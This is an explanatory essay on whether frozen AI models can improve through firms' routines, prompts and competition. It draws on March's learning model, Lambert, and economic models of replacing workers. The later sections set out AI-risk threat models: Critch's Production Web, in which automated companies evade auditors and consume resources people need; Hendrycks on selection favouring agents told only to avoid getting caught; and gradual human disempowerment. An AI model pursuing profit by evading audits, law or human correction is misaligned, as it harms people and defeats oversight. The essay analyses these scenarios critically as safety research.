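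Byrnes argues from how the systems work and offers an opinion about a test he has not run. His argument is plausible for the case he has in mind, in which a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" (Amodei's phrase for a large population of very capable AIs) is sealed off for a century and expected to return with new sciences. A retailer's refund work is different because it combines ideas already in the training data, such as suppliers, couriers and fraud, and Byrnes himself thinks that models do well at imitating someone who has spent a month on a standard subject. The retailer is not sealed off either, since its vendor sends new weights every few months, though these add only public knowledge and none of the retailer's own. Byrnes's argument therefore applies most strongly to a firm whose work is original research, and he warns readers not to infer from it that language models are stupid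 or can never reach superintelligence.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that Patel's stress on continual learning was "important and correct". He said that a human being has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning to get it. He imagined a superintelligence that resembles a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and goes out to become a programmer or a doctor, so its deployment would include a period of trial and error. Sutskever was describing what he would like to build, and he gave no evidence that a frozen model with good notes falls short. His endorsement does show that at least one person who builds AI models shares the concern.

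### More small tasks than engineers can handle

In a second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel noted that AI companies were paying for a large supply of simulated workplaces, in which a model practises tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel and receives a reward when it succeeds. This practice is reinforcement learning, and it changes the model's weights before release. Patel argues that such training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, since no human employee rehearses every program she may one day have to use. If models won't soon be able to learn that way, he argues, AGI is not close.

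Patel illustrates the problem with a conversation at a dinner. A biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point. Training might succeed for that laboratory's slides, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has a hundred other small judgements to make that day, many of them unlike yesterday's. Training a model for each would cost more than it saved. In Patel's view, people are valuable because they learn such things from a remark or a mistake.

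The dilemma is weaker than it looks. Patel himself considers the objection that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He agrees for browsers and similar tools but replies that most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company. Amodei gave a different answer in February. He said that Anthropic does not aim to cover every skill but wants enough variety for the model to generalize to tasks it has never practised, as earlier language models did once their training text became broad enough. A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggested settling the matter by checking whether models that have practised in more simulated workplaces pick up unfamiliar tasks faster after release. If they do, the advance training is a route to learning on the job and is little evidence of how far away that ability is.

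These replies don't answer the point about small tasks, which is the most serious of the three for an organization. The retailer has time for at most 21 of its A/B tests a year, while a clerk makes dozens of minor adjustments in a week and tests none of them formally. An engineer will fix the courier lookup because it affects 6% of cases, but she will never get to the customer who always orders two of everything and returns one. The limit is engineers' attention, though, so the problem would shrink if software could find and store such lessons without an engineer.

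### Whether learning is what holds models back

Patel's critics mostly agree that models learn poorly on the job, but they doubt that this explains as much as he thinks. In a reply to Patel's June essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that something else limits models on many useful tasks, probably most. At the time, models working alone on software could not match what a person could do in three hours, usually because they were bad at acting on their own or confused, and better memory would not have fixed this. He thought that learning might well be the constraint on Patel's podcast work, but that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably deal with it. A small firm that rents its model may find that harder now that OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning.

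Greenblatt also denies that human learning is different in kind. A person notices that something went well or badly and adjusts. A model could do the same through reinforcement learning, except that it is worse at judging its own work and needs many more examples to learn the same lesson. He regards both as differences of degree, and both were shrinking. He expects AI to fully automate AI research before it matches the best humans at learning from few examples. Patel finds this very hard to believe, because an automated researcher would have to discover how to learn while lacking a basic ability that children have.

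Later events give Greenblatt some support. By February 2026, Patel was rating models at perhaps seven out of ten for picking clips. His earlier five covered several tasks, so the comparison is rough, but whatever gain there was came without any model learning his preferences on the job. Amodei said in the same interview that lacking a year's experience at the company is not among people's main complaints about Anthropic's coding agent. Patel answered that programmers have an unusual advantage because the codebase serves as a written memory of past work, and he did not know how many other jobs have one. Amodei took this as a concession that if reading the code replaces six months of settling in, at least one kind of on-the-job learning can happen in the context. The exchange suggests that stored text works well where the work leaves a full record, which a kitchenware retailer's work does only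 in part.

Amodei has become more specific about how hard the problem is without changing direction. In an interview released on 30 July 2025 and transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said continual learning was probably another problem "that is not as difficult as it seems". He compared it to reasoning, which had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier but had since been overcome with reinforcement learning. Even if nobody solved it, he said, ten million Nobel prizewinners who could not absorb a new textbook would still make many discoveries in biology. In February 2026 he saw a good chance of a solution within one or two years and repeated that AI could do most of what he expects of it without one. His company sells frozen models, so he has an interest in both statements.

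Patel has not changed his view either. He told Amodei he was "a bit skeptical" that models would hugely change the world without the ability to learn on the fly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei* (2026), called him "remarkably obsessed" with the subject. Byrnes wrote his essay partly to dispute Amodei's suggestion that longer contexts might be enough.

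### What the view implies for danger

If Patel and Byrnes are right, a frozen model is weakest in settings unlike its training, where it would have to build up an understanding over months. This weakness limits harmful projects as well as useful ones, because an AI system pursuing a long scheme in unfamiliar conditions would depend on its notes just as the refund agent does. The limit gives little protection in familiar fields such as software, where models already have most of the knowledge they need. Amodei thinks perhaps all the national security and safety problems he worries about could arise without continual learning.

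A breakthrough would remove the limit, possibly for every copy of a model at once. Patel argues that an AI which learned as well as a person and merged the lessons of all its copies would in effect be learning every job in the economy, and could become superintelligent quite quickly with no further advance in algorithms. Copies of a frozen model can already share written notes, but merged weight updates would also let them share skills that nobody can write down. Greenblatt reaches a similar conclusion by comparing amounts of computation. He estimates that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ before long, over 3,000 times as much. A system that learned as much as a person does from the same amount of computation would therefore soon be far beyond any person. He adds that the change could be slower if efficient learning needs much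 more computation. Sutskever expects rapid economic growth but declines to say how rapid, because the world is large and parts of it move slowly.

Patel expects learning on the job to arrive gradually. He predicts that some company will release a flawed early version, rivals will work out how it did so, and learning at a human level will take another five to ten years. A co-writer of the scenario *AI 2027*, also replying to the June essay, gives even odds of human-level learning by the end of 2028. In the scenario, companies fine-tune their models every week, and later every day, on more and more data from real work.

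Frequent updates of that kind would cause a problem even in models far less capable than a superintelligence. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned, according to Transformer, that safety tests may stop being valid if a model keeps learning after release. The retailer would have the same problem when testing its refund agent. If the weights changed every night, a 17-day A/B test would compare two versions that no longer existed when the results came in.

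## The view that the organization does the learning

Patel judges a model as he would a new employee, by whether it gets better at the job. Other writers would judge the whole firm instead and treat the model as one fixed part of it. Between September and December, the refund agent's weights may stay the same while the retailer gets much better at handling cracked kettles, because it has corrected its documents, added a courier lookup and blocked double payments. Scholars of organizations described this kind of improvement decades before language models were commercially available.

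### Routines as memory

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave the idea its best-known form in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They start with what individuals can do, in the chapter *Skills*, and then treat a firm's routines, its regular ways of getting things done, as the equivalent of a person's skills. Firms "remember by doing", as AcaWiki's online summary of the book puts it. On this account, a retailer that stopped giving refunds for two years would lose much of its ability to handle them, even if it kept the manual.

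*Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March's 1988 review of the research, describes organizations as learning when they draw inferences from history and build them into routines. A routine passes on the lesson of an experience to people who did not have it. A clerk who joins the retailer next year won't ask for photographs of this supplier's kettles, though she has never seen a cracked lid, and neither will an agent running on a model that did not exist when the supervisor noticed the problem. But the rule doesn't include the reason for it, so it may stay in force long after the supplier has started making better lids.

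A prompt edit counts as learning in the behavioural school of research. *Technology Is Not Enough*, an article in the *MIT Sloan Management Review*, explains that this school treats learning as a change in an organization's programs, goals, decision rules or routines.

Changing goals is harder than changing the rest. In 1978 Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished two ways for an organization to correct an error. In single-loop learning, it changes its actions to reach a goal it already has, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets too cold. In double-loop learning, it also questions the goal, as a person might ask whether the room needs to be at 20 degrees. The retailer's engineers are doing single-loop learning when they edit prompts until more cases count as successes. Better prompts won't reveal that in some of those cases the customer simply gave up. To find that out,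 somebody has to call a few customers, and then somebody has to rewrite the definition of success.

Levitt and March explain why organizations seldom do this. Experience provides little basis for comparing one whole way of seeing the business with another, and when a policy fails, people who favour it tend to think nobody pursued it vigorously enough.

Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who studied navigation on US Navy ships, went further and argued that a group can carry out thinking that none of its members does alone. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he describes how a crew finds its position near land. Sailors on each side of the ship measure the directions of landmarks, a colleague records them, and another draws lines on a chart to see where they cross. When the gyrocompass failed as the ship was entering harbour, the team had to correct each measurement by hand. After some confusion,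 the crew settled into an efficient way of dividing the arithmetic. Nobody had designed it, and Hutchins argues that the team was using it before any member understood it. If he is right, an organization can find an improvement that did not begin as one person's idea.

### March's model of mutual learning

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the organization theorist James March used a small simulation to study what happens when an organization and its members learn from each other. The simulated reality consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Fifty members each hold a belief about every fact, which can be 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. Their beliefs start out random, so a typical member is right about ten facts, wrong about ten and undecided about ten. The organization also has a code, which is a set of official beliefs about the same facts. The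 code starts with no opinions.

Two kinds of learning then take place in every period:

- Members learn from the code. Where the code has an opinion that differs from a member's belief, the member adopts it with probability p₁.
- The code changes to match its better-informed members, those who are right about more facts than the code is. If most of them disagree with the code about a fact, the code adopts their view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ. Here k is the number in this group who differ from the code on that fact minus the number who do not.

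For example, if k is 3, the code changes 87.5% of the time when p₂ is 0.5, but only 27% of the time when p₂ is 0.1.

Nobody in the model observes reality directly. Members copy the code, including its mistakes, and the code is revised to match the beliefs of its better-informed members, including their false ones. Knowledge still tends to improve, because those members are right more often than the code is. Eventually everyone agrees with the code and learning stops, even if some of the shared beliefs are false.

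March ran each version 80 times and found that organizations whose members conformed quickly ended up knowing less. Organizations did best by far when members adopted the code slowly and the code adapted to them quickly. To see why, suppose a member is right about a fact that the code has wrong. If p₁ is 0.9, the chance that she still holds her view after two periods is only 1%. If p₁ is 0.1, the chance is 81%, which gives the code more time to learn from her.

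Groups that mixed fast and slow members also did better than uniform groups with the same average speed. The slow members supplied most of the new knowledge, while the fast ones gained most from it, so individuals had no obvious incentive to be slow.

March then let reality change, giving each fact a 2% chance of reversing in each period. With a fixed membership, the code improved at first and then decayed to no better than chance, because no member disagreed with it any longer. Giving each member a 10% chance of being replaced in each period prevented this decay. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some were right where the code was wrong.

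March's basic model makes slow learning look better than it is, because it compares what organizations know once learning has stopped and leaves out the time their members spend being wrong. A retailer whose staff took a year to adopt a rule against double refunds would lose a lot of money in the meantime.

### How well the model fits a firm with an AI agent

Prompts, policy documents and shared instruction files (texts that all of a firm's coding agents read before they start work) correspond closely to March's code. They record what the firm believes about its customers, suppliers or software, and the firm gives them to the model in each new session, much as it gives a recruit a handbook.

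An evaluation set is also part of what the firm officially believes, and the retailer uses its set of stored cases to judge which version of its agent knows more. March can identify the better-informed members exactly because he knows the true facts in his simulation. The retailer has only its answer key, so if the key contains an error, the retailer will favour whichever version makes the same error.

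The agent is a poor match for a member of March's organization. It usually follows a clear instruction at once, so its p₁ is close to 1. March's newcomers were useful because they held different beliefs, but a thousand copies of one model differ little beyond random variation between runs. Human staff vary more. A clerk who thinks photographs are pointless for other kettles too may quietly stop asking for them, and if her refunds turn out well, the retailer can learn from her. A new model release also adds some variety because it was trained differently.

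Unlike March's organization, the retailer has some direct contact with reality, because customers write back when an answer is wrong. But its knowledge is harder to pass on than the beliefs in March's simulation, which people can copy perfectly. Foss (2009), in *Bounded Rationality or Skilled Performance?*, argues that Nelson and Winter intended the idea of routines to capture tacit, firm-specific knowledge. If so, part of the retailer's refund routine remains with its staff, however good its prompts are.

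A firm may also become so good at using its present configuration that it rejects a better one. Levitt and March call this a competency trap. Suppose the retailer has spent a year adapting its prompts to one model and now succeeds on 80% of cases. Another model succeeds on 76% with the same prompts, but would reach 88% after three months' work. If the retailer compares the two today, it will keep the old model and continue refining its prompts for it. The alternative will then look even worse next year. Vendors sometimes force firms out of this trap by retiring old models.

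Levitt and March also describe superstitious learning, in which people are sure they have learned something but are wrong about what caused the result. If an engineer edits the prompt just before the Christmas rush ends, the easier cases in January will make the edit look like a success. An A/B test would correct this mistake if the firm has enough customers to run one.

### Adding machines that learn

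Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues (2021), in *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning*, extended this line of work to organizations in which machines learn as well as people. They used agent-based simulations, which show how a group behaves when many simulated actors follow simple rules. They mainly found that machine learning can reduce an organization's need for people to search for new ideas. In March's terms, a machine that draws its own conclusions from data can supply some of the variety that previously came from members who were slow to conform. According to a set of unsigned study notes, Lambton College's *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning*, this depends on the machine's initial ability to learn, and organizations with weak machines still relied on people to explore.

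In the simulations, people could also reconfigure the machines, which the notes describe as bringing them into line with people's current understanding of the problem. Sturm and colleagues found that this was largely beneficial, but that under some conditions the benefit shrank or turned into harm. The notes recommend a moderate amount. A likely reason for moderation, based on March's model, is that a person who keeps correcting a machine until it agrees with her removes a disagreement she could have learned from. For example, if the refund agent starts offering customers a spare lid instead of a refund and most of them accept, an engineer who treats this as a fault and forbids it loses a cheaper solution.

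When the environment kept changing, relying on knowledge from machines could help the organization learn, but only if it invested heavily in setting up the machines and coordinating them with people.

These results do not transfer directly to a frozen model, because the simulated machines learned from data. A simulation also shows only what follows from its own rules. *The Case of Human-Machine Trading as Bilateral Organizational Learning* (Sturm, Koppe and colleagues, 2021) offers some evidence from practice, from traders who worked with a machine-learning system. *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (Sturm, 2023) reports that the traders and the system together could outperform either alone, apparently because each learned from the other. But this was a single case, and the system, like the simulated machines, learned from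 data as it traded.

### The case from current AI systems

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied to Patel in August 2025 in his newsletter, *Interconnects*. He agreed that language models will not learn as people do, but argued that they do not need to, just as aircraft designers did not need to build a bird. He wrote that continual learning, as Patel presents it, is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem".

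Lambert thinks people have not yet given models a fair chance. He knew of nobody who had recorded everything relevant to their job in a form a model could easily read. By GPT-5 Pro's estimate, everything he had published in his newsletter came to only 500,000 tokens, which would fit in an existing model's context, though he had never tried it. He would bet that an agent with access to every post, labelled by topic and performance, could suggest useful changes to his writing. He also thinks people mostly ask a model for an answer in one pass, when complex tasks call for an extended search through their recent work. He expected better context management in 2026, and something that feels like rapid adaptation by about 2027.

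*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on Substack, similarly argues that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could work like on-the-job learning without a theoretical breakthrough. By July 2026 this approach had become common. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field largely frames continual learning as a problem of managing context. The approach's popularity does not show that it works, and Lambert's argument rests on a forecast and an experiment he had not run. He also excludes work such as novel biological research, which he says will require behaviours that models have to learn from scratch in training.

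Coding agents are the best current example of what Lambert has in mind. Suppose an agent working on the retailer's website keeps rounding discounts incorrectly. An engineer adds a line about rounding to the shared instruction file and writes an automated test that fails whenever the total is wrong. Every later session starts with that instruction, and the test catches the error even when the model doesn't follow it. A correction that might have taken weeks to spread among human programmers reaches every copy of the agent that day. Chroma introduces *Drew Breunig on the Origins of Context Engineering* (2025), its interview about building such systems, by claiming that the biggest gains often come from better context management rather than from the base model alone. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

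Lambert writes about AI systems and says little about firms, but the organization has to do much of the work he describes, such as deciding which records to keep, who may use them, and what counts as good performance.

### Do the people do all the learning?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that only the people learned. The supervisor noticed the cracked kettles, an engineer wrote the rule, and a manager approved it. On this view, the retailer only gained a record of what they learned, as a library gains a donated book. Nelson and Winter lend this view some support by granting in *Skills* that an organization's behaviour is reducible to its members' behaviour "in a limited but important sense". According to AcaWiki, routines ultimately reside in the knowledge of individuals.

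Evidence from factories suggests that individual learning is only part of the explanation. Research on aircraft production in the 1930s and during the Second World War found that labour costs fell as a factory built more airframes. The pattern was roughly

Cₙ = C₁n⁻ᵃ,

where C₁ is the labour cost of the first airframe, Cₙ is the cost of the nth, and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, each doubling of total output cuts the cost by about a fifth. According to Levitt and March, most studies find that a factory's accumulated output has a larger effect on costs than the growing experience of its individual workers, though that experience also appears to matter.

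March's model shows how an organization itself could learn. Every belief in the organization's code comes from some member, but the code can end up with a combination of true beliefs that no member held at the start. Tracing each belief back to a person would still leave the combination unexplained.

AI agents also weaken the claim that routines reside in individuals. Until firms could automate this kind of work, a written rule usually had no effect unless a person understood it. The refund agent can apply the kettle rule when nobody who remembers its origin is on shift.

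The sceptic's case is stronger on where new lessons come from. Suppose the supervisor and the engineers all leave. If the agent keeps settling 80% of cases, the retailer has kept what they learned. But the rate will probably stop rising, and it will fall as suppliers and policies change, because nobody is left to notice problems and revise the rules. Software can do some of this work. Kang and colleagues, for example, had a frozen model propose changes to its own harness. But Pan and colleagues found that most teams still wrote their prompts by hand, so at most firms improvements still depend on people.

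This dependence is a problem for a firm that hopes to save on wages. If the refund agent does well, the retailer will be tempted to cut its refund staff, who are the people most likely to notice when the official rules are wrong. If it cut them, it would keep its stored lessons but lose its best source of new ones.

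## The view that competition between firms does the optimizing

A retailer that cut its refund staff might never find out why its success rate had stopped rising. This may hardly matter for the market as a whole, because a rival with a better arrangement can take the retailer's customers. Some writers on AI risk think such competition could reshape the economy even if no single model, employee or firm learned anything.

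Suppose 100 shops of equal size rent the same frozen model. Ten happen to have arrangements that settle 85% of refund cases, while the other 90 settle 70%, so the market average is 71.5%. No shop changes its methods, but the ten grow by 20% a year and the rest shrink by 5%. After ten years, the ten serve 53% of all customers, and the market average has reached 78%. The figures are made up, but the effect requires only that shops differ, that the differences last, and that they affect growth.

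Competition can also select improvements that no shop could confirm for itself. The small shop that would need 840 days for an A/B test will grow or shrink whether or not it knows if its arrangement is better. Profit reflects slow outcomes, such as whether customers come back, though it also reflects rent and luck. Nobody has to decide what counts as an improvement, because an arrangement survives if it is profitable.

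### The Production Web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) took this idea to an extreme conclusion, trying to show how AI could lead to human extinction without any single person, company or machine being the cause. He defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that involves many agents and tends to reach the same result whichever of them carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and she catches up, so the process is robust. Different people lead at different times, so it is agnostic about who does what. Critch adds that persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than keeping one member away.

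His main story, the Production Web, begins with software that studies a company's finances and staff relations and recommends decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct staff without a manager. Companies that automate less fall behind, so nearly all companies automate more. The most automated ones start trading mainly with each other, in sectors such as materials, construction and robotic manufacturing, until they need nothing from outside the group. One of them develops an AI software engineer that upgrades the management software, and within a few years most of these companies have replaced their workers.

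People receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to show a court that the companies do harm. The companies switch to digital currencies because human banks are too slow, and auditors lose track of them. By the time people agree that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the companies are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs. They go on using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

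Critch then gives two variants with different details but the same ending. In one, companies automate engineers before managers. In the other, banks automate themselves and keep up, and governments demand regular reports. Countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

The order in which firms automate jobs affects who loses work first but not the final result, because automating one job leaves the pressure on the others in place. If the kitchenware retailer automates its buyers first and a rival automates its refund clerks first, each still has a human step that costs more than the other's automated one. This reasoning depends on the story's unargued assumption that software can eventually do every step more cheaply than people.

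Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a set course. If a shop brings back human review of every refund, its costs rise and it loses customers to cheaper shops until it drops the review or closes, even if nobody intends this. A commenter on the post objects that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, so the loop may be much weaker than Critch's argument requires. Critch recommends both easing the pressure and making each AI system safe, and other writers dispute whether safe systems would be enough.

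### Why institutions might stop serving people

The Production Web doesn't explain why companies and governments serve people now. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that they do so partly because they need people. People exert some influence deliberately, as voters, strikers and customers. They also have a less visible influence because economies run on their labour, states rely on them for taxes and soldiers, and cultures need them to pass ideas along. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Cafés, for example, sell coffee that people like because people can pay for it, and most people earn that money by doing work that somebody needs.

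Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this dependence through ordinary business decisions. If AI makes better and faster decisions than people, a firm that has a person check each one will be slower and more expensive to run than a firm that doesn't, and will lose business to it. Firms that expect to automate speed up the process. A retailer that plans to automate refunds in two years has little reason to train clerks now, and having untrained clerks makes automation more attractive.

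As people take part less in the economy, they lose influence. A strike has no force against a firm without staff, and people without wages can't influence production through what they buy. Kulveit and colleagues offer the rentier state as the nearest historical example. It lives on income such as oil revenue, so it can be less attentive to its citizens. They use this example to argue that if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could buy goods again but would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Gradual disempowerment is this loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states without any sudden takeover. It could leave people richer but unable to direct events, or unable to afford food and land.

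The argument is hard to test, since no large society has run without human labour, and even a rentier state needs people to staff its army and ministries. Employment figures may also be a poor guide to how far the process has gone. For example, a clerk who approves the refund agent's drafts without reading them still has a job but no longer influences refunds. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone, and such teams could win even if their output no longer reflected human values.

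### Selection without breeding

In a related argument from biology, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) points out that natural selection doesn't require genes, only variation, retention and differences in how fast variants spread. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks AI agents will meet all three conditions. Agents will vary because users will give them different goals and limits. They will retain traits without reproducing because firms will build new agents by customizing old ones or imitating a rival's. And agents that are more useful, or appear to be, will spread faster because they will win more users.

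Hendrycks bases the generalization on the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes in a population. Applied to the 100 shops, it is

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz),

where z is a shop's success rate, w is the factor by which its custom grows in a year, Δ marks a change over the year, and bars and E mark averages across customers. The first term on the right, the covariance, is positive when better shops grow faster. The second measures how much shops improve internally, which is organizational learning. In the example the second term is zero, and the first raises the market average by about a third of a percentage point in the first year. The model's weights appear in neither term, so selection can work on frozen models as long as something else about the shops differs.

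Hendrycks also predicts that selection will favour selfish agents, by which he means agents whose behaviour spreads them at others' expense, whether or not they intend anything. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has all the first agent's options and some extra ones, so it will tend to earn more.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts the three conditions but rejects the prediction. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), he compares AI development to dog breeding. Breeders got rid of aggressive dogs, and developers, customers and regulators likewise get rid of AI systems that cause trouble. He notes that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying became safer because passengers wanted safety.

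His reply is convincing for faults that buyers can see. But Boudry also quotes Darwin's remark that a breeder "can act only on external and visible characters". A plane crash makes the news, whereas a customer who gives up on a refund cannot know what the shop's prompt told the agent to do. The argument about disempowerment also does not depend on agents being selfish. Customers might well prefer a shop whose agent is honest, friendly and cheap, and it may be cheap because the shop employs nobody to supervise it.

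*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, instead criticizes Hendrycks for reaching such extreme conclusions by verbal argument when biology and economics have many formal models. The Price equation doesn't answer this objection, because it doesn't explain why any particular trait would be associated with growth.

Selection can also act before any firm fails, because directors watch their rivals. Ziekenoppasser-Powell (2026), in *Adopt or Be Undercut*, argues that directors have a duty to run a company efficiently, and that once rivals cut costs with AI, every other firm is judged against the lower cost. According to the paper, firms that don't adopt AI leave the market, firms that use it to assist existing staff get stuck, and firms built around AI from the start do best. The subtitle calls this structurally inevitable, but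 the abstract claims only that it holds under specified conditions. The paper is by one independent writer and relies on sketches of a few sectors, such as the British courts, so it illustrates the pressure without measuring it. The legal argument is also doubtful, since courts usually give directors wide discretion over how to run a business.

### Rebuilding the argument for a frozen model

None of these writers limits the argument to models whose weights don't change. In Critch's story, the companies' aims are encoded in opaque networks of parameters trained to produce profitable practices, and the companies' software upgrades other software. In a faster version of the story, organizations run by software start their own AI research within months. Hendrycks expects agents to adapt after release, perhaps thousands of times an hour. Kulveit and colleagues list rapid retraining among AI's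 advantages over human workers.

A version for frozen models is therefore an extension and needs its own defence. It would be valuable if it worked, because it would not need to assume that AI progress will continue without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for making that assumption.

The tuned parameters are fairly easy to replace. Critch places the tuning in the early days of the management software, and a frozen model's vendor also tuned its parameters before release. Each company could store its own practices in prompts, rules and evaluation sets, which differ between firms and which rivals can imitate.

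Software that upgrades software is a harder problem for the argument. A frozen model can rewrite a firm's tools and control code, including its own harness, but this doesn't change what the weights make possible, so the gains must eventually stop. The argument holds only if the gains last until firms can do without people. New releases from the vendor would make this more likely, but then some of the optimization attributed to competition would come from the vendor's training.

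The argument then has six premises:

1. Firms that rent the same model arrange it differently. This is already true.
2. Arrangements that pay spread, because the firms that use them grow or because others copy them. Critch and Hendrycks both rely on this, and how strongly it happens is an empirical question.
3. Arrangements that involve fewer people pay better. Kulveit and colleagues argue for this, but it fails wherever customers or the law insist on a human being.
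4. Some arrangement of the fixed model can do all of a firm's necessary work, including keeping the arrangement up to date, at a lower cost than any firm that employs people. The original arguments get this from continuing progress in AI. For a frozen model it is a new assumption, and the least certain of the six.
5. Institutions that no longer need people gradually stop serving them. This comes from Kulveit and colleagues and depends on historical analogy.
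6. People cannot undo the change once they recognize it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats delegation to AI as an existential concern only if people permanently lose the means to revise it. Without this premise, the argument predicts an upheaval that people might still correct.

If all six are true, people lose their influence for good even though nobody has changed a weight since the model's release.

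### The ability a fixed model would need

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats the replacement of a worker as a comparison of costs, adjusted for risk. The same comparison works for whole firms. Let r be the cost of running one copy of the model, including checks and the expected cost of mistakes, and let A be the output per copy in the best firm without people. Let w be the lowest wage people will accept, and H the output per person in the best firm without AI. The AI-only firm is cheaper when

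r/A < w/H.

To make people dispensable, it also has to be cheaper than every firm that combines people with AI.

A depends on more than skill at individual tasks. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model an economy in which firms hire people or rent identical copies of an AI with fixed abilities. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, separate competence, which is skill at tasks, from coordination, which is how well agents work together. In their numerical example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

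F/m = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1),

where L is the firm's competence, c is its average coordination, and φ is 1.75. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last factor is the cost of keeping everyone coordinated. As long as c is below 1, output per worker peaks at a size of φ/(1−c) − 1. Human specialists have a c of 0.75, so their best firm has six members. If c exceeds 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, and a single giant takes over any sufficiently large market.

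The specialists in the example are coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers, who score the reverse. A balanced team of six produces 13.8 units per person because its members make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose the AI scores 4 at both tasks, less than half of what each specialist scores at their own speciality, and that a copy and a person each cost 1. As the AI's coordination rises to about 0.85, its output per copy catches up with that of the human teams. The all-human firms then disappear, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

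In another run, the AI already coordinates well and its task skills rise slowly from 3 to 3.4. Specialists in a mixed firm gradually lose their places, and the last ones go when the score reaches about 3.3. When Imas and colleagues set the wage people will accept at a quarter of the cost of a copy, specialists in a small market keep their jobs even beside an AI that is better than every human at everything.

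Imas and colleagues present these results as scenarios and admit that the output formula is somewhat ad hoc. They consider current AI fairly poor at coordination, and cite OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who in September 2026 credited it with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs. A firm might improve coordination without retraining the model, for instance by giving all its agents a shared record of the work. Nobody knows whether that could take a fixed model past the threshold.

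The example also leaves out upkeep. Its tasks never change, but a retailer's suppliers and customers do, and so do the laws it must follow. Given the best configuration anyone could build, a fixed model would have to perform the tasks and coordinate its copies. It would also have to notice when the configuration needed repair because the world had changed, and make the repair. For instance, it would have to notice unprompted that one supplier's lids keep cracking. Fixed models would have to do all this in every industry the firms depend on, including mining and power-line repair.

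If a model fell short only on upkeep, a few people would still have work. Suppose one supervisor could watch for bad suppliers for fifty shops. Under competition, she would keep her job and might earn a lot, but the clerks in all fifty shops would still lose theirs. Similarly, an oil state needs its engineers, but that gives its other citizens little influence over the government.

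## The view that firms adapt slowly and people stay in charge

Firms have usually taken a long time to reorganize around a new technology, so AI-only firms that could undercut their rivals may be slow to appear. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. They expect people to remain in control throughout and to spend a growing share of their working time supervising AI.

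### Four stages at different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to economic effect into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require changes to organizations, customs and laws. In the case of refunds, a vendor releases a better model, a software company builds an agent on it, and the kitchenware retailer buys the agent. Diffusion would also include retailers reorganizing their refund departments and courts settling who pays for an agent's mistakes, which a better model does not speed up.

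Safety concerns slow the spread of AI where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A tool from the health-software company Epic shows why buyers might be cautious. It warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly been detecting the doctor's diagnosis.

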